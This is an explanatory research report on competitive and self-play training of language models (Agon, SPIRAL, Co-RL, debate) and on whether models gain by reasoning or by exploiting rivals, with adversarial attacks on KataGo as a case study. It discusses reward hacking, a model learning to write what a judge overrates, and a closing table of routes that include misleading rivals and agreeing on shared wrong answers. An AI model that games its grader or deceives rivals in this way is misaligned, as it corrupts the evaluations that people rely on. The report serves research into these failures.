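# Whether a model can win a competitive training game by exploiting its rival's blind spots instead of reasoning better

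## How models are rewarded for beating or grading one another

In a training game, a language model's reward depends on what another model does. The other model, its rival, may attempt the same problem, criticise the answer or grade it. Researchers pair models this way partly because answer keys are expensive, and Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, expect them to become scarcer as models take on reasoning that people cannot reliably evaluate. A key also checks only the final answer, so Beliaev (2026), in *Agon*, wants a rival to judge the reasoning behind it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, note that in two-player games a copy of the model is a convenient opponent because it improves as the model does. Researchers hope that a model can win these games only by reasoning better, but it might also win by finding out what its rival gets wrong.

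### Learning from scores

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own answers. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes the model as a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible next token a probability based on the text so far. Each token the model picks is an action.

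During training, the model writes several answers to a problem, something scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The adjusted model then writes the next batch. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual sources of the score: a checker that compares answers with known solutions or runs a program, another model, or human preferences. The training loop is the same for every source, so a rival can replace an answer key without any other change.

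Agon and Co-RL both use a version of this loop called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does away with that network. It samples a group of answers to the same problem and compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group. The result is the answer's advantage:

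A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the reward of one answer, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in its group. A positive advantage makes the answer more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. Two other terms limit how far a single update can move the model and how far the model can drift from a reference version of itself. In the usual form, only the outcome is scored, so every token in an answer receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to a sound step or a wasted one.

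Suppose a model writes four answers to a problem, and an answer key marks one right and three wrong. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. The right answer gets 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. With two right and two wrong, the advantages are 1 and −1. With three right, each right answer gets about 0.58 and the wrong one gets about −1.73.

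With right-or-wrong rewards, a right answer's advantage equals the square root of the ratio of wrong answers to right ones in its group. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) warns that a right answer therefore gets more weight the rarer it is within its group, even if the model reached it by chance.

Only relative differences between rewards within the group affect the advantages. If all four answers earned an extra point, the rewards would be 2, 1, 1 and 1, but the advantages would not change. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would not change the advantages either.

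### Why a unanimous group teaches nothing

If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, each reward equals the mean, so the numerator and the standard deviation are both zero. Some implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and others discard the group. Either way, the model learns nothing from the computation used on that group. Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the model has no success to imitate when every answer fails and no failure to move away from when every answer succeeds.

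They also prove an exact version of this point for right-or-wrong rewards. The update from a group points in the direction that separates its right answers from its wrong ones, scaled by the standard deviation of the rewards. This scaling factor is zero when the answers are all right or all wrong, 0.43 when one in four is right, and 0.5, its maximum, when they are evenly split. The lone right answer in the example therefore carries a large weight, but its group as a whole pushes the model slightly less than an evenly split group would.

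Groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong are common. If a model solves a problem with probability p, this happens in a group of G answers with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, that is under 1% on a problem the model solves half the time and about 43% on one it solves nine times in ten. Bay and Yearick put the overall rate at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates.

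A model learns nothing from a judge that accepts every answer or rejects every answer. It learns only when the judge accepts some answers and rejects others, and the formula doesn't depend on whether those judgments are correct. If all four answers are wrong and the judge accepts one by mistake, that answer has an advantage of 1.73, the same as a correct answer would have had in its place.

### Who decides the reward

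Training games differ most in who or what decides the reward. In Agon, two models take turns as drafter and challenger. The drafter writes a first solution, and the challenger reads a summary of it before solving the problem itself. Both solutions are graded against an answer key.

GameSmith replaces problems with text-based two-player games, such as placing marks on a grid, betting with hidden cards or negotiating over resources. The model plays against a copy of itself, and the game program computes who won. The rules serve as the answer key, so the reward is only as good as the program that implements them. Li and colleagues have a language model write new games but keep the reward code fixed. A second model from a different family then implements each game from the same description, and the researchers reject any game where the two implementations disagree about an outcome.

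Co-RL trains two models without an answer key. The models share no parameters. Each writes several answers to the same problem, and its most frequent answer becomes the other's target. Yang and colleagues describe the method as cooperative, since neither model gains when the other fails. It is still a training game because each model's reward depends entirely on what the other writes. When one model's most frequent answer is wrong, the other is rewarded for repeating it and not for answering correctly.

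In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), the model's rival is the model itself, acting as a judge. The model writes answers and then grades them without seeing a correct answer, which makes it a reference-free judge. Zhou trains the model with direct preference optimization rather than GRPO. This method takes pairs of answers, one that the judge accepted and one that it rejected, and makes the accepted answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The formula differs from GRPO's, but the model still learns only from the judge's distinction between accepted and rejected answers.

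In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) train one model both to write solutions and to criticise them. A separate, weaker model judges the debate, and its parameters stay frozen throughout training.

| Who decides the reward | Example | What earns reward | Outside check during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer key, plus the rival's result | Agon (Beliaev) | Challenger: 2 for a correct answer, 3 if the paired draft was wrong, 0 for a wrong answer | Known answers or unit tests |
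| The rules of a game | GameSmith (Li and colleagues) | +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss | A program that applies the rules |
| A rival's majority answer | Co-RL (Yang and colleagues) | 1 for matching the rival's most frequent answer, otherwise 0 | None |
| The model's own verdict | Self-play with a reference-free judge (Zhou) | Acceptance by the model itself | None |
| A separate frozen judge who hears two sides | Debate (Kenton and colleagues) | Solver: the share r of the judge's votes in its favour; critic: 1 − r | None |

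The Agon row leaves out a small bonus for correct formatting, and the debate row leaves out penalties for bad formatting and for long critiques.

### Reward hacking, blind spots and exploitation

A reward stands in for a goal that its designers cannot measure directly. Reward hacking means raising the reward without achieving that goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects it with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target. Early in training, a higher reward tends to go with better answers. This stops being true as continued training pushes the model towards unusual answers that the evaluator handles badly. Wang and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which performance on the true objective gets worse. This report also counts cases in which the reward rises while accuracy stays flat.

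Every source of reward has blind spots that a model can exploit. Human raters tend to favour an authoritative tone, so a model can learn to sound authoritative. An AI judge's biases carry over into the reward. A checker of final answers is harder to fool, but it gives a valid derivation and an invented one the same score if both end in the same number.

A blind spot is a kind of error that a model systematically makes or fails to notice. It has to be systematic because training can amplify only what recurs. A judge that accepts one wrong answer in ten at random adds noise that favours no particular kind of error. But if a judge always overlooks a dropped minus sign, an answer that drops the sign gets a positive advantage whenever the judge accepts it and rejects the alternatives. Over thousands of problems, the model will drop more signs, even if it has no representation of the judge and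 no intention to deceive.

Exploitation is reward that a model gains from the weaknesses of a particular rival or judge, and that either brings no gain in solo accuracy (how often the model solves new problems alone) or disappears against fresh rivals. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if an opponent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, a player who always chooses paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and draws the rest. The same player would win and lose equally often against an opponent who plays all three moves equally, and would lose more often than win against one who favours scissors.

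Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, observed the same thing in trained agents. When each agent treated the others as part of its environment, its behaviour overfitted to the agents it had trained with and failed to generalise. Language models can have this problem too. In *MARSHAL* (2025), a study of strategy games, models trained against fixed expert opponents did markedly worse on games outside their training than models trained against themselves.

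### What counts as reasoning better

The main measure of better reasoning is a model's accuracy when it works alone on new problems, checked against an answer key. On problems it has seen before, memory could account for the score. In Agon the two models answer in sequence, so the pair's accuracy can rise because the second model has a draft to read, even if neither has become a better solver.

Reward earned inside the game is a poor substitute for this measure. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a model playing a copy of itself always has an average reward of zero across the two sides, whether it improves or gets worse. Li and colleagues therefore judge progress by average single-attempt accuracy on 13 outside benchmarks in mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning.

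Solo accuracy is an incomplete measure because a lucky guess counts as a solution, and a critic can get better at finding errors without solving more problems. So a model's wins must also hold against rivals it did not train with. A critic that has learned to find real errors should still persuade a new judge, while one that has learned which phrases sway its training judge probably will not.

### Two expectations

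Beliaev makes the optimistic case that to win, a model must out-reason a rival that has seen its work. A rival with different blind spots can catch errors the model would miss in its own answers, and because both models keep learning, neither can rely for long on a weakness in the other. On this view, competition evaluates reasoning in a way that checking the final answer cannot.

Training reinforces whatever raises the reward. If a rival or judge has systematic blind spots, learning to exploit them may be easier than learning to reason, and the model will then do better at the game without being right more often. Two models that reward each other may also come to share the same errors, and then neither can correct the other.

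## The case that a rival rewards better reasoning

Beliaev argues that GRPO teaches a model to write more on hard problems instead of thinking better, because it checks the answer against a key without judging how the model reached it. Each restart or "let me reconsider" is another chance to reach the right answer, and if one succeeds, GRPO reinforces the false starts along with it. When Beliaev trained a small model this way on hard mathematics, the model's average answer grew from about 6,100 to 8,100 tokens, while its accuracy rose only from 23% to 30%.

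Beliaev sees no practical way to grade reasoning directly. There is no answer key showing which step of a solution was the insight and which was filler, and a separate model trained to score steps would be expensive and hard to check. Agon therefore leaves the grading to a rival.

### Why the grader should be a different model

A model could check its own work, but Beliaev expects it to repeat the errors it made the first time. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested models on identical errors, presented either as the model's own output or as coming from outside. Most of the models tended to correct the outside errors but miss the same errors in their own output. This failure rate averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026). It was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a leading commercial model at the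 time.

The same experiments complicate the argument, because adding the word "Wait" cut the failure rate by 89.3%, so the models mostly had the knowledge to catch these errors but did not use it. The models also caught the errors when the text seemed to be someone else's. So a second copy of a model might catch much of what the first copy missed, just by reading it as someone else's work.

Beliaev wants a rival of similar strength that fails on different problems, and expects that a much weaker model would imitate the stronger one. Agon's experiments test neither condition. Its two models share a frozen base model, and each adds a small set of trainable parameters called an adapter, about 2% of the base's size. The adapters initially differ only by random noise, so any difference in blind spots has to develop during training. Beliaev did not measure whether it did.

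### One step of Agon

Each training step goes as follows:

1. The drafter writes eight solutions to a problem. The answer key scores them, and the drafter receives an ordinary GRPO update. Its reward does not depend on what the challenger does next.
2. Each draft ends with a summary of the derivation. The challenger receives this summary without the final answer, and without the long private reasoning that came before it. The prompt warns that the attempt may or may not be correct and tells the challenger to verify it and solve the problem independently.
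3. The challenger writes one solution for each summary. The key scores these too, and a correct solution earns extra if the paired draft was wrong.
4. The challenger receives its own update, and the two models swap roles for the next step.

Withholding the final answer is only a precaution against copying, since a worked summary often implies it.

Beliaev illustrates the intended effect with an exchange written by hand. The problem is to integrate x√(1 − x²) from 0 to 1. The drafter substitutes u = 1 − x² but drops a minus sign, writing du = 2x dx instead of du = −2x dx, and gets a negative value. The challenger rejects that value because the function is never negative between 0 and 1, so its integral cannot be negative. It restores the missing sign and gets 1/3, in a response about a quarter as long as the drafter's.

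Because the roles rotate, each model practises solving problems from scratch and checking the other's solutions. After training, the pair answers new problems the same way. One model drafts a solution, and the other reads the summary and gives the final answer.

### What the pair scored

The main experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with about 600 million parameters. Beliaev trained it on 3,000 hard math problems from the DeepMath collection and tested it on 300 others. Every training method allowed the same number of solutions per training problem.

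| Method | Passes per test problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 1 | 23% |
| GRPO | 1 | 30% |
| One model trained to refine its own attempts | 2 | 32% |
| Two untrained copies revising each other's answers | 2 | 34% |
| GRPO model revising its own first answer | 2 | 35% |
| Cooperative pair: the challenger reads the draft but earns nothing extra for beating it | 2 | 46% |
| Agon | 2 | 61% |

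Beliaev credits 16 points to the exchange of drafts (46% against GRPO's 30%) and another 15 to competition (61% against 46%). But the first comparison gives the exchange two passes and GRPO only one. When GRPO also gets two passes, the exchange's advantage is 11 points. Beliaev also reports that Agon's gain is about eight times the untrained pair's, but measures both gains from GRPO's 30%. Measured from the untrained model's 23%, Agon gains 38 points and the untrained pair gains 11, a ratio of about three and a half.

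Each of these figures for a trained method comes from a single training run, so Beliaev did not measure how much the results vary between runs. With 300 test problems, chance alone gives a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way. Beliaev also tested each pair with either model drafting and reported whichever order scored higher on the test problems. If the two orders were equally good, this selection would add one or two points on average. That is far too little to explain Agon's lead over GRPO, and the cooperative pair benefited from the same selection.

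The 61% is the pair's accuracy. Beliaev also tested the drafter alone, and it solved 46% of the problems, 16 points more than the GRPO model, although each adapter had received only about a quarter as much practice at solving from scratch. Beliaev suspects that learning to verify and correct drafts also helps a model solve problems unaided. The drafter's result is the best evidence in Agon for better reasoning as measured by solo accuracy. It does not show that competition was responsible, because Beliaev did not test the cooperative pair's drafter alone.

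Agon's lead over GRPO shrank on larger models, from 31 points at 0.6 billion parameters to 24 at 1.7 billion and 12 at 4 billion. The lead was 20 points on Qwen3.5-2B and 15 on Gemma 4 E4B, which comes from a different developer. Beliaev expected small models to gain most, because more of the problems are hard for them. In all these comparisons, Agon had two passes and GRPO had one. GRPO gained five points from a second pass on the smallest model.

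The pair trained on DeepMath also outscored GRPO on two other mathematics benchmarks without further training. It scored 75% to GRPO's 68% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 64% to GRPO's 52% on MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems. On programming problems checked by unit tests, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 18% untrained, 24% with GRPO, 29% as a cooperative pair and 34% with Agon. The ordering matches the mathematics results, but the five-point gap between cooperation and competition is within the margin of error.

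Agon's final answers were also shorter, averaging 3,500 tokens against GRPO's 8,100, although the main reward does not favour brevity. Beliaev interprets this as denser reasoning. The challenger may instead need less exploration because it starts from its rival's draft. When that draft was correct, the challenger's answers averaged 2,300 tokens. Beliaev does not report the drafts' length, so the pair's total token count is unknown.

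### Games whose rules name the winner

Agon needs problems with known answers. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training models on games, where the rules determine who won. One model plays both sides of tic-tac-toe, a negotiation over resources, and Kuhn poker. Kuhn poker uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card, and if one player bets another chip, the other must match it or fold. As in GameSmith, the model earns 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and nothing before the game ends.

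Training on the games improved the model's answers to exam questions, even though the games contain no such questions. Qwen3-4B-Base, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, averaged 34.0% on eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics. After 400 training steps on the three games, it averaged 44.5%. Its score on AMC-23, a set of competition problems, rose from 42.4% to 61.6%. An 8-billion-parameter version improved from 39.5% to 49.6% on the eight benchmarks.

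Practice at games might help even without competition. To check this, Liu and colleagues trained the same model to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model. Its average score was 39.7%, and roughly doubling the number of games did not change it. When they repeated the comparison with three random seeds, self-play scored 44.5% and imitation scored 39.6%, with a spread of about half a point in each.

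Ordinary training on mathematics problems with an answer key did slightly better than the games, at 46.0%. Applying self-play after that training raised the average to 47.9%, so the games taught the model something the mathematics training had not. The gains were smaller for models already trained to follow instructions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose by 2.0 points, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct by about the same. Some of the base models' ten-point gain may therefore be ability that other training would also have brought out.

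Liu and colleagues also looked for reasoning habits that might carry over from the games to mathematics. In Kuhn poker, a player with the jack cannot win a showdown, because the other card must be higher. Facing a bet, the player loses one chip by folding and two by calling. The model learned to write out such comparisons, and it solved an equation in whole numbers by working through the possible values in a similar way. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to classify 290 game transcripts and 46,792 mathematics solutions. By its classification, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions late in training. Explicit calculation of expected gains appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, since most mathematics problems do not call for it. The habits became more common as scores rose, which is consistent with the games teaching the habits but does not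 prove that they did.

### How self-play can lose the reasoning

Self-play improved reasoning only with a particular way of calculating the advantage. Liu and colleagues do not compare several answers to the same problem as GRPO does. They subtract from each reward a running average of the rewards earned in the same game from the same seat:

A = R − b

Here R is the reward for the game, and b is the running average for that game and that seat.

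One seat often has an edge over the other. At the end of training, the model won 62.4% of its matches against itself when it went first. If these had all been matches of a single game, the first seat's average reward would have been 0.624 − 0.376, or about 0.25, and the second seat's about −0.25. The average over both seats is always zero, so subtracting it would leave first-seat play with a positive advantage on average and second-seat play with a negative one, regardless of how good the moves were. If each seat's own average is subtracted instead, a first-seat win counts for 0.75 and a first-seat loss for −1.25, and the advantages in each seat average out to zero.

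Without the separate averages, the model stopped reasoning. The text it wrote before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing. Its accuracy on mathematics benchmarks fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150.

Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy updates. The rival was learning throughout but could not prevent the collapse, probably because it was the same model. When one player stops reasoning, so does the other, so neither loses more often.

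### Why a learning rival is harder to exploit

Beliaev expects self-play to stall because copies of a model share its errors, whereas Liu and colleagues got their gains from a model playing itself. Both agree that the rival must keep learning. A fixed rival has fixed weaknesses, and a model trained against it will learn to exploit them whether or not that takes any reasoning.

If a fixed opponent in Kuhn poker folds to every bet, a model that always bets wins a chip every time and has no reason to look at its card. If the opponent learns to call with a queen or a king, betting with a jack loses two chips every time. The model now has to consider its own card and what the opponent might hold. The opponent can then learn to exploit any new habit the model forms. If both sides keep adapting, the only strategies that last are those with no weakness to exploit, and the hope is that finding them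 takes reasoning.

Liu and colleagues tested the first half of this argument by training Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn poker against opponents that did not learn. Qwen's win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, a small commercial model from Google, rose from zero at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384, but its average on the eight benchmarks fell slightly, from 34.0% before training to 33.4%. The average was 29.6% after training against Mistral-Small-3 instead, and 43.4% after training by self-play on the same game.

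A model that reasons better will also beat a fixed opponent more often, so the rising win rate alone is not evidence of exploitation. It becomes evidence when the benchmark average stays flat. But individual benchmark scores moved in opposite directions. The model trained against Gemini gained eight points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and lost nearly thirteen on AMC-23. Exploitation may also not be the only reason it gained so little overall. It lost every game in the early measurement, and a model that never wins has no successes to reinforce.

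A self-play model that reasons better should also do well against opponents it has not met. After training on all three games, the model's win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash rose from 18.2% to 47.1%. An instruction-tuned model won 49.1%, so the self-play model had not become unusually strong. On harder versions of the games, such as tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board, the self-play model won 36.1%, compared with 18.4% for the model trained by imitation and 11.0% for the untrained one. Liu and colleagues warn that a model could still win through a bug in a game or a repetitive trick, although they saw no significant cases.

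Other groups have also found learning opponents more useful than fixed ones. In *Search Self-play* (2025), one player proposes tasks and another solves them. When only the solver learned, its reward quickly levelled off near 0.9 out of 1, and the solver began to overfit to the fixed proposer's tasks. Training both players gave the best average score.

*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) reports that, in a card game, an agent trained against its current self did better than one trained only against a fixed rule-based opponent, even when tested against that opponent. The researchers suspect that the fixed opponent kept leading games into the same few situations, which may be why training against it did not even teach the agent to exploit it well. Training against the current self also worked slightly better than training against a mix of earlier versions,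 though the researchers think the mix might prove more robust with longer training.

The language model in *MARSHAL*, also trained by self-play in strategy games, improved the scores of teams of models it joined by 3.5% on average across benchmarks and by up to 10.0% on AIME, a mathematics competition. Agon adds no evidence on fixed rivals, because Beliaev never trained a model against one.

A learning rival that earned reward whenever its opponent failed could also set impossible or meaningless problems. *SAGE* addresses this by having one copy of a model write and answer a problem that another copy tries to solve. The setter earns a positive reward only if its own answer is right and the solver's is wrong. For models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, this raised scores by up to 10% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and up to 8% on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. Training on code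 also improved performance in mathematics, and training on mathematics improved performance in code.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) had no such check on the setter. One model played both the setter, which wrote instructions, and the solver, which followed them. A separate reward model scored the responses, and the setter got a higher reward when they scored badly. In some of the experiments, play degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests with Python code, even when code was clearly unhelpful. Both players were learning but the reward model was not, so it kept overrating code.

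To fix this, Kuba and colleagues added a quality score, which the original untrained model gave by checking each exchange against seven criteria. Both players received this score, so their interests were no longer strictly opposed, and the researchers found that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of instruction following, the resulting model beat the original in 40.6% of comparisons, having been trained without any data. GRPO with training data reached 40.9%, and continuing from that GRPO model with self-play raised the figure to 43.1%. These results also depended on a change of reward model, because with the earlier one, higher rewards had not improved AlpacaEval scores for any method.

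## The case that a rival can be beaten without reasoning better

A reward for winning reinforces whatever beats the current rival, which may be much easier than playing well. Game theory explains why beating a particular rival differs from playing well, and a series of attacks on Go programs shows how large the difference can be, even when the rival is stronger than any human.

### The best reply to one opponent

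The rock-paper-scissors opponent described earlier plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, always playing paper scores 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round on average. Always playing rock scores 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and always playing scissors scores 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. Paper is therefore the best response, meaning the strategy that scores highest against this opponent. If the opponent switches to always playing scissors, the paper player loses every round.

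A player who picks each of the three moves at random with equal probability earns 0 on average against any opponent. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. A strategy's exploitability is how much more a best response earns against it than the equilibrium result. It is 0 for equal random play, 0.25 for the opponent who favours rock, and 1 for always playing paper, which is the best response to that opponent.

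A player can compromise by tossing a coin each round and playing paper on heads and a random move on tails. On average, this earns 0.125 a round against the opponent who favours rock and loses at most 0.5 a round to anyone else. The poker program in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) was designed for a similar compromise. It uses the record of earlier hands to adapt to weak opponents, and it won significantly more from them while staying competitive against near-equilibrium play.

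Ordinary training includes no such compromise, since each update favours whatever beats the current rival. If the rival is learning too, it answers paper with scissors, the first player answers scissors with rock, and the rival answers rock with paper. Both players can repeat this cycle indefinitely, improving against each other at every step without getting better at the game. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, guard against this by sometimes training a model against an earlier version of itself, because a model that trains only against its latest version may lose to older ones.

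Even when both players reach a strategy without weaknesses, it may involve no reasoning. Random play in rock-paper-scissors is one such strategy, and some training games for language models have similar solutions. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes a game in which an attacker writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers and a defender responds. If every prompt were harmful, the defender could win by refusing everything, so the researchers also have the attacker rewrite harmless prompts. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) discusses a game in which a challenger sets problems for a solver. The challenger has a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the solver does, and the solver's best reply is to do nothing. The researchers therefore do not want self-play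 to run long enough to explore the rules fully.

### A novice that beat a superhuman program

In Go, two players place stones on a grid to surround territory, and they capture a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search that looks ahead through possible moves, and it plays better with more search steps per move.

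The researchers froze KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary started from a random network and learned only from its own moves, because training on KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo. It first played against early, weak versions of KataGo, then later ones, then versions with more search. While planning a move, the adversary could query KataGo's network to predict the reply, but it had no access to the network's parameters.

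Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and the adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

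They then trained a second adversary against the repaired program, using 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It also beat the original KataGo, winning 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. At ten million steps, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

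This adversary builds a small group that looks lost, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. A human of KataGo's usual strength would easily see the danger, but KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that such networks struggle to judge groups that loop round and connect to themselves. These groups are normally very rare, so the networks encounter few of them in self-play.

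The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is weak against people. A Go novice among the researchers beat it, and it ranked about 17 kyu, a novice's level, after more than 2,300 games on a public server. It planned its moves as if its human opponents were KataGo, though the researchers doubt that a more accurate model of them would have helped much.

The adversaries' success also depended heavily on which program they faced. While the first adversary was training against the latest KataGo, its win rate against an older version fell to about 22%. The second adversary won only 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, though even those few wins are remarkable for a novice-level player.

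The idea behind the attack transferred far better than the attacking program did. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's games and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the server. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they searched 100,000 steps per move. Other people have since used the attack on several more programs. These programs learned in similar ways and shared the blind spot, so a trick can keep working against a rival the player has never faced.

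### Defending KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions that occur during the attack. By May 2023, the second adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network that used only 32 search steps. But after further training against the improved networks, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 steps.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, including KataGo's own continued training on attack positions. A new adversary using a variant of the ring attack won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 network when KataGo used 65,536 search steps. Another adversary used an unrelated trick against the December 2023 network, getting KataGo to give away two stones that it could not retake because the rules forbid repeating a position. This adversary won 91%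 of games when KataGo used 512 steps, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

As their next defence, the researchers tried an arms race, which is closer to a training game in which both sides learn. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo could beat every earlier adversary, but the last adversary won 42% of games against it at 65,536 steps. A separate adversary, trained with under 5% of the final KataGo's computation, won 81% at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096. The arms race made attacks harder but did not stop them. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, so KataGo had learned to handle the particular rings it met but had not learned the general lesson that a human beginner can pick up.

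For the last defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the type used in language models. The new program reached the level of top human players, but a version of the adversary retrained against it won 78% of games. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the network type was not the cause. They suspect self-play itself, because a program that plays only an opponent with its own strength and habits is unlikely to explore unfamiliar positions. They suggest training against a larger and more varied set of attacks, or against a population of different opponents.

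The KataGo project moved its main training run to transformers in August and September 2026. The published attacks predate those networks, so it is unknown whether the new networks resist them. The project rates its networks by playing many different KataGo networks against each other, "to avoid rock-paper-scissors", but an outside opponent could still find a weakness they share.

This kind of exploitation also works outside Go. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar test in the fighting game Street Fighter. Policies trained by playing each other were generally harder to exploit than one trained in the single-player game, but a new policy trained as an exploiter eventually beat all of them more than half the time.

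### Habits of language models

Language models have habits that an opponent could learn. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six recent models on matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose one of two options. One player, Row, earns more when the choices match, and the other, Column, earns more when they differ. Foster made Row's prize for matching on one option eight times the base prize. In equilibrium Row should still choose each option half the time, because any other mix makes Row predictable. Reasoning step by step, the models chose the option with the large prize 95% to 99.7% of the time.

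In this game, Column earns two base prizes when the players' choices differ and one when they match. Against a Row who plays the equilibrium mix, Column averages 1.5. Against these models, a Column who always picked the opposite of a model's usual choice would average between 1.95 and 2, about a third more.

When the prizes were equal, the models chose each option about half the time, but only because Foster varied the order in which the prompt listed them. Each model picked the first option listed at least 96% of the time, so an opponent who knew the order could have won almost every round. Giving the models a random number generator helped them follow stated probabilities, but most could still be exploited when they chose their own strategy.

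A model can learn through reinforcement to profit from such habits. Piche and colleagues trained several open models with a version of GRPO on three games in which players do better together by cooperating but each is tempted to take more. In one game, two players divide items worth 1 or 10 points, sometimes more to one player than to the other. A cooperative player leaves an item to the player who values it more. A greedy player asks for everything and gets all of what the cooperative player gives up and half of whatever both ask for. The models became greedy in all three games, and they could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that was too cooperative at low reasoning effort.

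Asking for everything takes no careful reasoning, yet it beats a generous opponent. Piche and colleagues also trained a model to cooperate but punish greed, and an opponent trained against a frozen copy of it did not learn to exploit it. They show that language models can be exploited and that training can reduce the problem, at least in small games.

Results against several opponents are harder to interpret. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), a model trained with GRPO played a game between a hider and a seeker. Against an opponent that follows a simple rule, it scored +38.3 as seeker and +33.4 as hider. It roughly broke even against an opponent that models how others learn, and against GPT-5.4 it scored −8.6 as seeker and −17.5 as hider. These scores could mean that the model learned to exploit simple play, or that it is a moderately good player that beats weak opponents and loses to strong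 ones.

A model can also get better at a game with almost no change in its general ability. In *GIFT* (2026), changing the training opponent from Gemini-2.5-Flash to Qwen3-14B raised a small model's success rate at tic-tac-toe from 46% to 75%. Its score on MATH fell from 25.8 to 22.4, while its scores on several other benchmarks rose. *GIFT* concludes that the choice of opponent mainly affects performance at the game itself.

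### Six ways to win

The routes open to a language model depend on what the training game rewards and on what the model can see or change.

| Route | How it raises the reward | Where it could work |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the rival's habitual mistakes | The model prepares for errors that this rival keeps making | Two-player games; Agon's extra reward for correcting a wrong draft |
| Taking the answer from the rival's draft | The model repeats a solution that was already right | Agon, where the challenger reads a summary of the draft |
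| Misleading the rival | The model bluffs, or writes something that causes the rival to fail | Card games, negotiation, games in which one model sets problems for another |
| Impressing the rival's judgement | The model writes what the judge overrates | Grading by a reference-free judge; debate |
| Agreeing with the rival | Both models settle on the same answer, right or wrong | Co-RL |
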